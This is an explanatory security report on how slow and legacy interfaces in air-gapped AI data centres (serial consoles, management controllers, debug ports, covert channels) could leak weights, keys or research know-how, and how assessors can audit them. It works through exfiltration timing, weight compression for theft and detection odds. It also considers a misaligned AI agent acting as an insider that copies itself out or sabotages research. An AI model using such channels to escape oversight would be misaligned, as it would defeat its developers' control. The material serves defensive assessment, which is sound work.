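# Slow and legacy interfaces as ways out of isolated AI systems

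## What an air gap is and which connections remain

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks. Armed forces and operators of industrial plant have relied on air gaps for decades, and the practice is now spreading to AI. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends isolated AI systems for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with input from engineers at the leading AI companies, would put the development, training and internal use of the most capable models on an air-gapped network.

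A server unplugged from the network still needs restarts, cooling, repairs and software, and each need tends to come with its own connection. Many of these connections are old, and most people think of them as slow. An assessor judging the server's isolation has to find them all and decide whether any could carry something important out or let something harmful in.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap more narrowly than everyday use does. The two systems have no physical connection, and data crosses between them only when a person moves it, for example by carrying a disk across a room from one computer to the other. Data can therefore cross an air gap, and in practice it has to.

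Several weaker arrangements are also loosely called air gaps. A firewall is a device on a live connection that passes or blocks traffic according to rules, so a wrong rule or a stolen password can open it. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, call firewalls often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and tampering by suppliers. A sandbox confines a program to a workspace on a machine that may itself be fully connected. It is weaker than a firewall in one respect, because it exists only in software. Guo and Tomlinson warn of "breakout" attacks, in which malicious code escapes from the workspace to the computer underneath. A data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, protects better than either, but it also fails Shirey's test because it is a physical connection that works automatically. So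 does a gateway with an outbound rate cap, which limits how many bits per second may leave a protected area.

What the gap surrounds also matters. The air-gapped network that Thiergart and colleagues describe may span several sites joined by encrypted links. "Air-gapped" therefore means little until the assessor has drawn the boundary on a plan and marked everything that crosses it.

### One rack of AI servers

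The DGX GB200, a cabinet of AI hardware that draws about 120 kilowatts, is a concrete example of the connections that remain. According to the *Hardware* page of NVIDIA's user guide, it holds 72 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI) in 18 compute trays, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs. Each compute tray has four 400-gigabit-per-second ports for traffic with other cabinets.

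Another fast network handles storage and day-to-day administration. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes how to assemble such racks into a cluster, lists Internet access among this network's ordinary functions. A buyer who wants an air gap has to remove that access from the design. A competent team will check these big data networks first because they are the obvious place to look, but the rest of the rack gets less attention.

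Each compute tray has a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to monitor temperature and power draw, restart the server and diagnose faults remotely. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, it works independently of the server's operating system. It can also change how the server starts up and replace its firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The controller's independence allows it to work when the server has crashed, but also means that security software running on the server may be unable to monitor it.

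The management controllers have their own network, called the management or out-of-band network. The data centre's system administrators usually maintain it, and it connects to their own machines. Each compute tray has three management ports of 1 gigabit per second, one for its own controller and two for controllers on its network cards. Each switch tray also has three management ports, and each of the eight power shelves has one. By NVIDIA's figures, that makes 89 in a single rack. NVIDIA intends this network for devices that should be "physically isolated from system users", but a network isolated from users can still connect to the outside world, so someone has to check where its cables lead.

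Each switch tray also has a serial console. A serial line is a cable link that sends bits one after another between two devices, usually slowly and without network addresses. A console on such a line gives a network engineer a plain text screen for setting up the switch or rescuing it when the network is down. The default speed is 115,200 bits per second. The socket has the same shape as an ordinary network socket, so an assessor can't tell them apart at a glance. To avoid walking to the rack, engineers sometimes attach a serial-to-network converter (or serial device server), a small box that makes the line reachable from outside the room over a computer network, though no faster.

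Debug ports are harder to find. These hardware connections give engineers direct access to a chip's internal state, and manufacturers use them to test new boards and diagnose failed ones. Often nobody at the data centre looks after them day to day. Product guides for buyers tend not to list them, so the assessor has to examine the board or ask the manufacturer.

The rack's power shelves also exchange signals over their own cables, and its liquid cooling has leak sensors. Beyond the rack are pumps, chillers and a building management system. All of this is operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Responsibility for it normally falls to facilities staff or, where the operator rents space in a commercial data centre, partly to the landlord. NVIDIA leaves the customer to supply the building management system, and Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling to a separate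 NIST effort. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they could lead everyone to overlook a cooling controller that connects to its manufacturer.

Two more connections are temporary. One is a technician's laptop, which is plugged into a console or debug port for an hour, may have been on the Internet that morning, and is maintained by the technician's employer, often an outside contractor. The other is removable media, such as disks and USB sticks, which bring in updates and take out logs. The security team usually writes rules for using them, but some engineers follow the rules better than others. Removable media have a poor security record, but the operator cannot simply ban them because an air gap depends on somebody carrying data by hand. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher,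 described attackers who drop USB sticks in a car park and wait for an employee to plug one in. He added that anyone can buy, for $180, a USB cable with a hidden device that communicates wirelessly.

### What "low-bandwidth" can mean

There are some large differences among these interfaces, but people tend to call most of them low-bandwidth, meaning they carry few bits per second, and then stop worrying about them.

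Some links, such as the serial console, are slow by design. An attacker who completely controls the console is still limited to roughly the speed its hardware supports, so an assessor can estimate how long a theft would take by dividing the size of the data worth stealing by the speed of the line.

Other links are faster than they seem. A management port of 1 gigabit per second is about 8,700 times faster than the serial console in the same rack. It probably has a reputation for being slow because the data port beside it is 400 times faster. Thiergart and colleagues prescribe encrypted disks and similar media for transfers too large for their capped network link, even though carrying disks by hand seems slower still.

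The remaining cases are physical effects that nobody meant to carry data, so an inventory of cables will not reveal them. A working computer draws varying amounts of power, warms up, makes noise and gives off radio waves, all of which can reveal what it is processing. These signals are called compromising emanations, and the standards for protecting against them are known as TEMPEST. Nevo gives the example of a common form of encryption in which multiplying two numbers uses a different amount of electricity from squaring one, so an eavesdropper who records the power draw can work out the numbers involved. Such leaks need only a listener, while a covert channel also needs a program inside the system that deliberately sends information through something not meant for communication, for instance by making the machine work harder and rest in a pattern.

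The distinction matters for rate caps. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some thought capping the output of systems that hold a model was extremely useful, while others thought it both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Either way, a cap limits only the link it is applied to, so it loses most of its value if a forgotten management port offers a faster route.

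### Who might use a connection, and for what

Defenders most often discuss the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model. RAND cites training costs for two older models, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy cost a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. A thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes (trillions of bytes), which makes exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of information out of a protected system, easier to notice and prevent.

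Research know-how lacks the protection that size gives model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some valuable techniques fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Cryptographic keys are also small. A channel far too slow for the weights may be more than fast enough for these, so whether a channel is too slow depends on what is being sent. Incoming traffic can also do harm. A command that restarts a server or alters its firmware takes very little data, and a cap on outbound traffic won't block it.

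Three parties might try to use such a connection. The first is an outside attacker, who must either reach it, perhaps through a supplier, a contractor's laptop or a converter left on the office network, or get close enough to pick up emanations. For the most capable attackers, Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

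A human insider already has a badge and can carry a disk or attach a device. Nevo calculates how fast this risk grows with the number of insiders. If fifty employees can read the weights, the employer is 98 percent confident in each, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

The third party is the AI system itself, particularly if it is an agent, a model that takes actions such as running code to complete a task. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among the insiders because they act autonomously. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) as a distinct insider threat because they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. An agent cannot pick up a disk, but it works inside the machine all day, often with permission to run code, so the interfaces that matter most for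 it are those that software on its server can reach. Like any other sender, it would also need something on the outside to receive what it sent.

### Five security levels, and why the question arises now

RAND sorts the protection of AI models into five levels, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) is for amateurs, along with experienced hackers who spray attacks at nobody in particular.
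- SL2 is for most professionals who want an easy opening and put only moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 is for criminal syndicates and for insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 is for most of the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, of which the most capable countries can run more than a hundred a year.
- SL5 is for most of the few operations to which those countries give top priority.

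RAND calls for complete network isolation of the weights only at SL5, where it would bar engineers from attaching an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve that level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3.

A model that a company uses internally for AI research keeps much of its value when cut off from the internet. A model that serves customers has to be online, which is why isolation used to look commercially hopeless. Thiergart and colleagues start from the internal use and want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Buildings and hardware take years, so developers have to choose the controllers, ports and cooling systems for those sites about now. Governments are also working on this. The US AI Action Plan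 calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026 is early groundwork for security guidelines.

The assessor first calculates how long each link would need to move the weights, a key or a page of plans, to identify which links deserve a close look. The assessor then checks consoles, management controllers and debug ports at the racks, follows every serial line to its far end, and compares the findings with the ways attackers have got into isolated industrial plants. Sound, light, radio and power lines need a separate assessment. The assessor then goes through the whole list again, this time assuming that the AI system itself is looking for a way out. It is worth checking the site against the security standards, and deciding whether to remove, limit or watch each interface, only after these steps.

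## How long a slow connection takes to leak weights, keys or plans

Dividing an asset's size by the speed of a link gives a first estimate of how long a leak would take. A thief may be able to compress the asset first, so the full formula is:

T = M / (c × R)

T is the time in seconds, M is the asset's size in bits, and R is the usable rate, the bits per second a thief could actually get through the link. The compression factor c is how many times smaller the thief can make the asset before sending it, so c = 1 means no compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula for theft through a public chatbot service. It writes compression as a fraction, such as 1/32, and multiplies by it, which gives the same result.

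For a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 8 bits, M is 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Suppose the only way out is the serial console on a switch. With the settings in NVIDIA's manual for its Spectrum-6 switches, the line adds a start bit and a stop bit to every eight bits of data, so only four-fifths of the console's 115,200 bits per second, or about 92,000, carry data. Without compression, the transfer takes 87 million seconds, or about 2.75 years.

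The same switch has a management port that runs at 1 gigabit per second. Transferring the weights through it takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. According to NVIDIA, the port can also run at 100 megabits per second, at which the transfer takes 22 hours. These are best cases for the thief, because the weights have to reach the port first and the small computer behind it may be too weak to use the port's full speed. An assessor who wants to rely on either obstacle should test it.

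Smaller assets give very different answers:

| Way out | Usable rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte research document | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow covert channel | 1 bit/s | about 4 minutes | 93 days | about 250,000 years |
| Serial console | about 92,000 bit/s | 3 milliseconds | 87 seconds | 2.75 years |
| Management port | 1 Gbit/s | under a microsecond | 8 milliseconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |

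The key is in the table because RAND calls for at least 256-bit encryption of stored weights at Security Level 2 and above. Someone who already has an encrypted copy, perhaps on a stolen disk, needs only the 256-bit key to read the whole terabyte.

The round figure of 1 bit per second is plausible. Gligor (1993) calculated rates of about 0.5 and 48 bits per second for two covert channels in one operating system of the time, in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government manual. Even at 1 bit per second, the key leaks in a few minutes.

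### Adding up the ways out

R is the total rate of all the ways out, because a thief can split a large file and send the pieces in parallel. Gligor recommends adding up the rates of parallel channels when analysing the threat to a particular site, although the US criteria that his manual explains did not require it. The rack described earlier has nine switch trays, each with a serial console. If each console had its own connection to the outside, the transfer would take 112 days instead of 2.75 years.

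If the nine lines instead run into one converter with a single cable to the outside, R can't exceed the speed of that cable. Likewise, the total that could leave through the management ports depends on what connects their network to the outside, if anything does. The rates to add up are therefore those of the connections that cross the boundary of the air gap.

The fastest link provides most of the combined transfer rate. Using nine serial consoles alongside one management port would cut the two-hour transfer by less than seven seconds, so finding a forgotten fast link matters far more than measuring the slow ones precisely.

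Published estimates often count only some of the routes by which data can leave a system. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on a model server's outputs, but assumes that the thief has no side channels and cannot upload the weights through a developer's laptop. Those assumptions are reasonable for research on a single problem, but an assessor has to include the routes they exclude.

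The estimate also depends on how much of a link's speed a thief could use. Gligor's manual tells evaluators to assume the best case for the attacker, with no noise and no delays. Other programs running on the same machine can cut a covert channel's rate by up to about 75 percent, but a defender can't count on them to be running at the right moment. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which proposes outbound rate caps for AI data centres, argues that a thief could probably use only a small part of the outgoing traffic, since the rest is genuine answers that customers read. This seems right for a busy service, but an idle console has no customers, so a thief could use its full speed.

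Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who receives data through 200,000 accounts on a text chatbot and can hide stolen bits in a tenth of the text. That comes to about 56,000 bits per second, which is less than one unwatched serial console carries.

### How small the weights can get

So far c has been 1. Developers already compress their models by up to about four times without much loss to run them more cheaply, but they need to use the compressed weights quickly, whereas a thief can wait. Brown and colleagues tested how far a model can shrink if the thief accepts a damaged copy and repairs it with further training after the theft.

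Their best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired it with further training, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 56.5 percent for the original. The repair used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.01 percent of the amount in the original training. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed copy must have retained the model's knowledge.

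Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The trillion-parameter model in the example is already down to 8 bits per parameter, so the same result would shrink it only about sevenfold. Transferring it over the serial console would then take about 144 days. It is easy to count the same compression twice, so the safest course is to calculate the transfer time from the final number of bits per parameter.

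The exam score probably overstates the copy's quality. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the copy predicted ordinary web text, where its log loss (a measure of error) was 3.69, up from 3.28 for the original. This means it gave the correct next token roughly a third less probability than the original did. The copy is still a useful model, but "a small loss of accuracy" is a fair description only of its exam results.

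Results for the larger Qwen2-7B were weaker. The original scored 70.5 percent, while repaired copies scored 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per parameter, 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits and 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits. At 3 bits, an existing compression method did just as well. If the trillion-parameter model behaved like this one, a thief willing to accept a five-point drop would need just over a year on the serial console. However, Brown and colleagues gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is hard to tell whether the model is harder to compress or the repair was too short.

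Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might be compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. Compared with an 8-bit copy, that would be 80-fold, and would cut the 2.75 years to less than two weeks. They extrapolated this figure from weight error, the average gap between the original numbers and the compressed ones. A small average gap does not guarantee that the model still works, and they did not run the full evaluations on this model because they lacked the resources. Their argument that larger models are easier to compress also rests mostly on weight error. The lowest setting they tested on the exam was 0.58 bits per parameter, on Qwen2-1.5B, which lowered the score by eight points.

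None of this work involved compressing a trillion-parameter model. A compression factor of about seven is reasonable for planning, since it is at least based on a model that someone repaired and examined. An assessor who needs the console to be safe even at a factor of 80 should not rely on its slowness.

To steal weights this way, the thief must already control the server and be able to read the weights unencrypted. Compressing them also takes computation that the defender might notice. Changing the model itself offers only limited protection. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but it became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They had more success with a hidden watermark that survives further training, although they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark can help trace a stolen copy but does not prevent the theft. Lowering R helps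 prevent it, whatever the value of c.

### What a long transfer gives the defender

A slow leak gives the defender more time to catch it. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance that a transfer of T days finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent. At that rate, the full 2.75-year transfer has a 37 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and the sevenfold compressed version has an 87 percent chance. If better monitoring raises p to 1 percent, the chances fall to about 1 in 24,000 for the full transfer and 23 percent for the compressed one.

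The 0.1 percent is an assumption that Brown and colleagues call highly situational, and their model does not account for heavier traffic probably being easier to notice. Still, the calculation shows that a slow connection gives little protection by itself. On a console that nobody logs, p is close to zero, so a thief willing to wait 2.75 years could finish with little risk of being noticed.

A model becomes outdated during a long transfer, which makes it less valuable to the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for 2.75 years, the thief could train an equally good model from scratch with about a seventeenth of the original computing. Most of a model is also worth much less than all of it, so the thief may have little of use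 after the first two years. However, training the replacement with so little computing requires the newer techniques, and those may be written down in a document that takes 87 seconds to steal.

### Know-how has no size defence

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques algorithmic insights. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so even the most valuable ones may have no "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Attention was one of the field's most important ideas, yet participants in their workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

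The low-bandwidth channels the paper discusses are mostly of this kind. It draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, whose top concern was human spying. It therefore gives a reason to think that the small files in the table are worth a serious attacker's time, but it is not evidence that anyone has taken an insight out through a serial line.

They say that large insights, such as a training system that needs tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal. That is true if someone has to memorise the code or explain it in conversation, but much less true if the code can be sent over a cable. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to two megabytes, which the serial console can carry in about three minutes.

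How much such a theft matters depends on who receives it. Unlike a set of weights, a training method is not ready to run, and it is useless to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. To someone who can apply it, the method could be worth more than any one model, because it improves every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights lose their competitive value within weeks, while others may keep it for years. An assessor would therefore have to ask the research staff which documents would still matter in a year, because file size is no guide to this.

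### Why capacity misjudges short secrets

Engineers usually rate a channel by its capacity, the highest long-run rate at which it can carry messages within a given margin of error. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that capacity can be badly misleading when the secret is short.

They imagine a channel that makes no errors but keeps getting slower. The first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the message grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 40 bits take about 35 years. Zero capacity correctly describes what happens to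 long files, but a four-digit PIN fits into 14 bits and would leak in about 16 seconds.

The other example is closer to what an assessor might meet. A channel carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, even though 100 bits have leaked. A technician's laptop that is connected to a serial console for one hour a year behaves a little like this. Averaged over the year, the link carries about 10 bits per second, which looks harmless. In that hour, however, it could carry out 41 megabytes, or about forty of the research documents in the table. An hour on a management port at full speed could carry out 450 gigabytes, nearly half the weights.

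Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. For each system, someone has to decide what leak is tolerable, judged by the message's length, the time it takes to send and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives intact. They set no thresholds, which they expect to vary with the sensitivity of the secret. Fidelity is the easiest of the three to overlook, but Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lose most of its bits and still be worth stealing.

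Gligor gives two examples that show how much the tolerable rate can vary. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of farmland and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so fewer than 0.2 percent of them leak in an hour, and he considers the threat negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, 100,000 times slower than the first, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that each key expires before all of it has leaked.

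The satellite case is somewhat doubtful because it depends on no single image being important. If one image shows something more sensitive than crops, the relevant time is the 200 seconds it takes to leak that image. M should be the size of the smallest piece of data that would do real harm if leaked, which for a research archive may be one page.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable link speed, R = M / (c × T), where T is now how long the secret has to last. For weights that must stay safe for two years, the limit is about 127,000 bits per second without compression, and a single serial console is under it. Sevenfold compression lowers the limit to about 18,000, which the console exceeds. For a one-megabyte plan that matters for a year, the limit is a quarter of a bit per second. For a 256-bit key that the operator changes every day, it is 0.003. No console or management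 port is anywhere near that slow, so the operator has to keep keys where the link can't reach them.

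## Checking server consoles, management controllers and debug ports

The rack described earlier has 89 management ports, nine switch consoles and some debug connections that buyers' guides leave out. All of them are fast enough to leak a short key, so the assessor has to find out who could reach each one and what that person could do from there.

### What a management controller can do

A management controller gives an administrator almost as much control over a server as standing in front of it. Most controllers let the administrator monitor and restart the server, change its firmware and start-up settings, and open a remote console. The console shows the server's screen and accepts keystrokes over the network, so an administrator can reinstall the operating system from another building.

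The controller can do all this because it has its own firmware, operating system, network software and network address, as TechSpot explains. It runs on standby power, so it normally stays on as long as the server is plugged in. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warns that the controller's capabilities persist after the server shuts down. An assessor therefore can't assume that shutting down a server closes its management port. Someone has to unplug the power or network cable to do that.

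If the controller has its own network port, its traffic never passes through the server, so security software on the server cannot see it. SecurityWeek's list of defences that can miss a compromised controller includes software that watches for suspicious behaviour on the server, intrusion detection systems, and checks based on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records what the server ran as it started. A monitor on the management network, though not one on the data network, would detect a controller contacting a new address, even if it couldn't read the message. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware protection, therefore seems to go too far in calling network monitoring "blind" as well.

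An attacker who takes over a server's management controller (BMC) may then be able to take over the server itself. In a test, NVIDIA's researchers took over a controller and then got into the server's operating system without any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which lets a server start only software with an approved signature, was off on that machine. Turning it on is a sensible precaution, but NSA warns that an attacker who controls the BMC could disable both Secure Boot and the TPM. Such an attacker could also alter data on attached disks and spread malicious code across the network.

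Guo and Tomlinson cite NVIDIA's study in their July 2026 draft for NIST, and count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The draft lists four kinds of weakness in management controllers: leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, memory errors, and ways to move from the controller into the server. Its main remedy for firmware attacks is a hardware root of trust, an unalterable component that checks software before it runs. The assessor should ask whether that component checks the management controller's firmware as well as the server's. The draft covers the subject briefly and makes no recommendations specific to management controllers, so it gives the assessor no list of settings to check.

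### The 2023 guidance and the first flaw on CISA's list

NSA published more practical advice in 2023 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA (2023) said in its announcement that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers. According to SecurityWeek, the agencies advise operators to replace default passwords, check routinely for new firmware, monitor the firmware's integrity and put the controllers on a separate virtual network. Operators should protect unused controllers too, because someone may connect one by accident.

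A virtual network shares its switches with other traffic, and only the switches' settings keep the two apart. This separation is a reasonable minimum for an ordinary company, but at an air-gapped site one wrong setting could undo the isolation, so the assessor should prefer separate switches and cables.

In June 2025, CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Eclypsium, which had disclosed the flaw that March, says it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The flaw is in MegaRAC SP-X, controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the controller's Redfish interface (a web-based standard for managing servers) could become an administrator without a password. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) rates its severity 10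 out of 10.

NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists version 12 before 12.7, version 13 before 13.5 and several NetApp products as affected. SecurityWeek also names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI released a fix in March 2025, but server makers then had to work it into their own firmware. In late April, Gigabyte was still telling customers that its updated firmware would be available for download. CISA gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix, or to stop using the product if they couldn't.

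The listing means that someone used the flaw in a real attack. It is not evidence that anyone used it to cross an air gap, and an attacker with no route to the controller could not have used it at all. But such flaws are a particular problem for isolated sites, because someone has to carry in every fix by hand. If that happens twice a year, a controller could go months without a fix for a flaw whose details are public.

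A controller can also be compromised before it arrives. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious controller firmware could remain on a rented cloud server after the server passed to the next customer. Used or repaired machines could carry the same risk. The assessor should ask whether anyone compares the controller's firmware with the manufacturer's signed version before a server goes into the rack.

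The GB200 systems also have an HGX Management Controller (HMC). An inventory based on network sockets would miss it, because the three management ports on each compute tray belong to other controllers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw that could let someone with administrator access to the BMC become administrator of the HMC. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* gives its severity as 6.7, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a software update. The score is moderate partly because the attacker needs to control the BMC first, so it is reassuring only if the BMC is well protected.

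### What researchers disclosed in 2026

In April 2026, Cisco released an update for CVE-2026-20093, a flaw in its Integrated Management Controller. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* (2026) rates its severity at 9.8. According to Cisco, a remote attacker could become an administrator without logging in.

A flaw in IBM's Power servers, published in July, could let a user with a read-only account gain administrator rights, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7868* (2026). It affects firmware versions FW1060.00 to FW1060.71 and FW1110.00 to FW1110.20. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-7868* gives it a severity of 6.5. The flaw would matter most where an operator has given out read-only accounts freely, perhaps to a program that collects temperatures, assuming they can do no harm.

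A much larger set of flaws followed in August, when the security researcher HD Moore presented work by his company, runZero. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports 123 confirmed flaws across eight vendors, most of them unpatched at the time. runZero's list of affected products includes OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware, and hardware from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. TechSpot adds NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC, so buyers of NVIDIA hardware should ask which models and versions are affected. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws that let attackers bypass the login or raise their privileges.

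runZero is releasing the details of each flaw as vendors' disclosure deadlines pass. For controllers that still have no patch, it recommends accepting connections only from trusted addresses and watching the remaining routes more closely. Moore also advises operators to switch off IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers, wherever they can, and to stop the server's own software from reaching its controller. He wants each controller isolated from the others too. This goes further than the 2023 guidance, because controllers that share a virtual network may be able to attack one another. Factory passwords need replacing even if they are random, since Moore found that some manufacturers choose them from too small a range.

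Reports from that summer give different counts of controllers exposed to the internet. TechSpot gives more than 86,000, of which as many as 75,000 have a weakness in IPMI's password protection that researchers published in 2013. Kerner gives about 51,000 that respond to IPMI, of which no more than 25,000 reveal password data an attacker could crack. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports a separate count of more than 36,000 with a 13-year-old IPMI flaw. The counts may differ because the researchers scanned for different services.

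For an isolated site, Moore's figures from inside corporate networks are more useful. He scanned 126,761 controllers there and found at least one critical flaw in nearly 29 percent. An air-gapped AI site might do better because it has stricter rules, or worse because updates arrive late. Within a rack, the 18 compute trays normally run the same firmware, so a given flaw is likely to affect all of them or none. Administrators can check their own machines with OOBscan, a free scanner Moore has released.

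A controller can also end up on the wrong network by accident. Kerner explains that in many servers, the server and its controller share a single network socket. If the controller's settings reset, it may get an address on whatever network the cable leads to. A safely configured controller could therefore later appear on the main data network without anyone having moved a cable. Separate sockets, like those on the GB200, make this less likely, but rechecking the settings after every repair or firmware update is still worthwhile.

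### Consoles and console servers

In a large data centre, operators often connect the switches' serial lines to a console server, a box with many serial sockets and a network connection. It works as a serial-to-network converter for many devices at once and usually has its own accounts and logs. Servers often don't need one, because their management controllers already give remote access to their consoles.

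A console server puts every device attached to it behind one login. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, 2026) describes a flaw in Opengear's CM7100 console servers, CVE-2026-102212, that gave full control without a password to an attacker who could reach the web interface. When Cerne's company, Armadin, tested the flaw, it could then access every device connected to the console server's serial lines. Opengear has released a fix, but its website lists the CM7100 under end-of-life products, so later flaws may not be fixed.

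A switch normally requires a password from anyone who connects to its serial line. But engineers sometimes disconnect without logging out, and on some devices the session stays open for the next person who connects. The assessor can check for this by connecting to each console and seeing whether a login prompt or an open session appears. In an open session, a single command that joins two networks could create a route thousands of times faster than the console itself.

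A console server's other connections determine whether it breaks the air gap. Some models contain a mobile-phone modem so that engineers can get in when the site's ordinary network connection fails. In an isolated data centre, the modem is a link to the outside world that a cabling plan won't show. The assessor should look up the exact model and inspect the unit for an antenna or a SIM card. Removing the modem is safer than turning it off in a menu, since someone could turn it back on.

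### Debug ports and their locks

A debug port lets a factory or repairer control and read a chip's pins, for instance to check its soldered connections. It often gives the same access to the chip's memory and processor state. The port works even when the chip can't run ordinary software. An attacker with that access might read keys or weights from memory, or change the code that runs next.

Leaving the connector off finished boards makes casual misuse harder, but the electrical contacts may still be there. A manufacturer can shut the port permanently by blowing fuses, which are tiny links inside the chip, but it then loses one of its best tools for finding out why a chip failed.

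Cryptographic authorisation is a compromise. The port stays locked, and when someone asks to open it, the chip produces a random number and opens the port only if it receives a reply containing that number and validly signed by the manufacturer or another approved party. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old authorisation, and a careful design also ties each authorisation to one chip.

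With this arrangement, the port is only as safe as the key that signs the authorisations. The assessor needs to know who holds that key and whether a repair firm could get a port opened without telling the operator. The assessor should also ask whether any boards are engineering samples or early production models, because these may have arrived with debugging still enabled.

Most attacks through a debug port require someone to open the machine. But on some server boards, the management controller connects to the processor's debug port so that engineers can diagnose a crash remotely. Locking the cabinet is not enough for these boards, and the assessor has to treat the port as part of the management network.

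Confidential computing may not solve the problem. It processes data inside a protected area of the hardware, which Guo and Tomlinson say keeps the data from the data centre's operators and the server's operating system. But Thiergart and colleagues report that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators (chips such as GPUs) exclude physical attacks, so the makers do not promise that the protection will hold against someone who has opened the machine.

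They also point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell, the GPU generation in the GB200, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The assessor therefore has to ask about that processor's debug port as well as the GPU's. NVIDIA may well have locked both, but confidential computing alone doesn't prove it. Better evidence would be a written statement from the manufacturer for the exact model, together with attestation (a signed report from the chip about its identity and software). The assessor should check whether the attestation report also shows if debugging is on.

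Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to control access to their own memory and to resist physical tampering. They advise AI developers to approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed. Operators with racks already installed have to rely more on locked cabinets, tamper-evident seals and supervised repairs.

### Five questions for each interface

The assessor can ask the same questions about a management controller, a console or a debug port:

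- Is it present? The assessor should inspect the hardware as well as the parts list, which may omit debug contacts and controllers without their own sockets.
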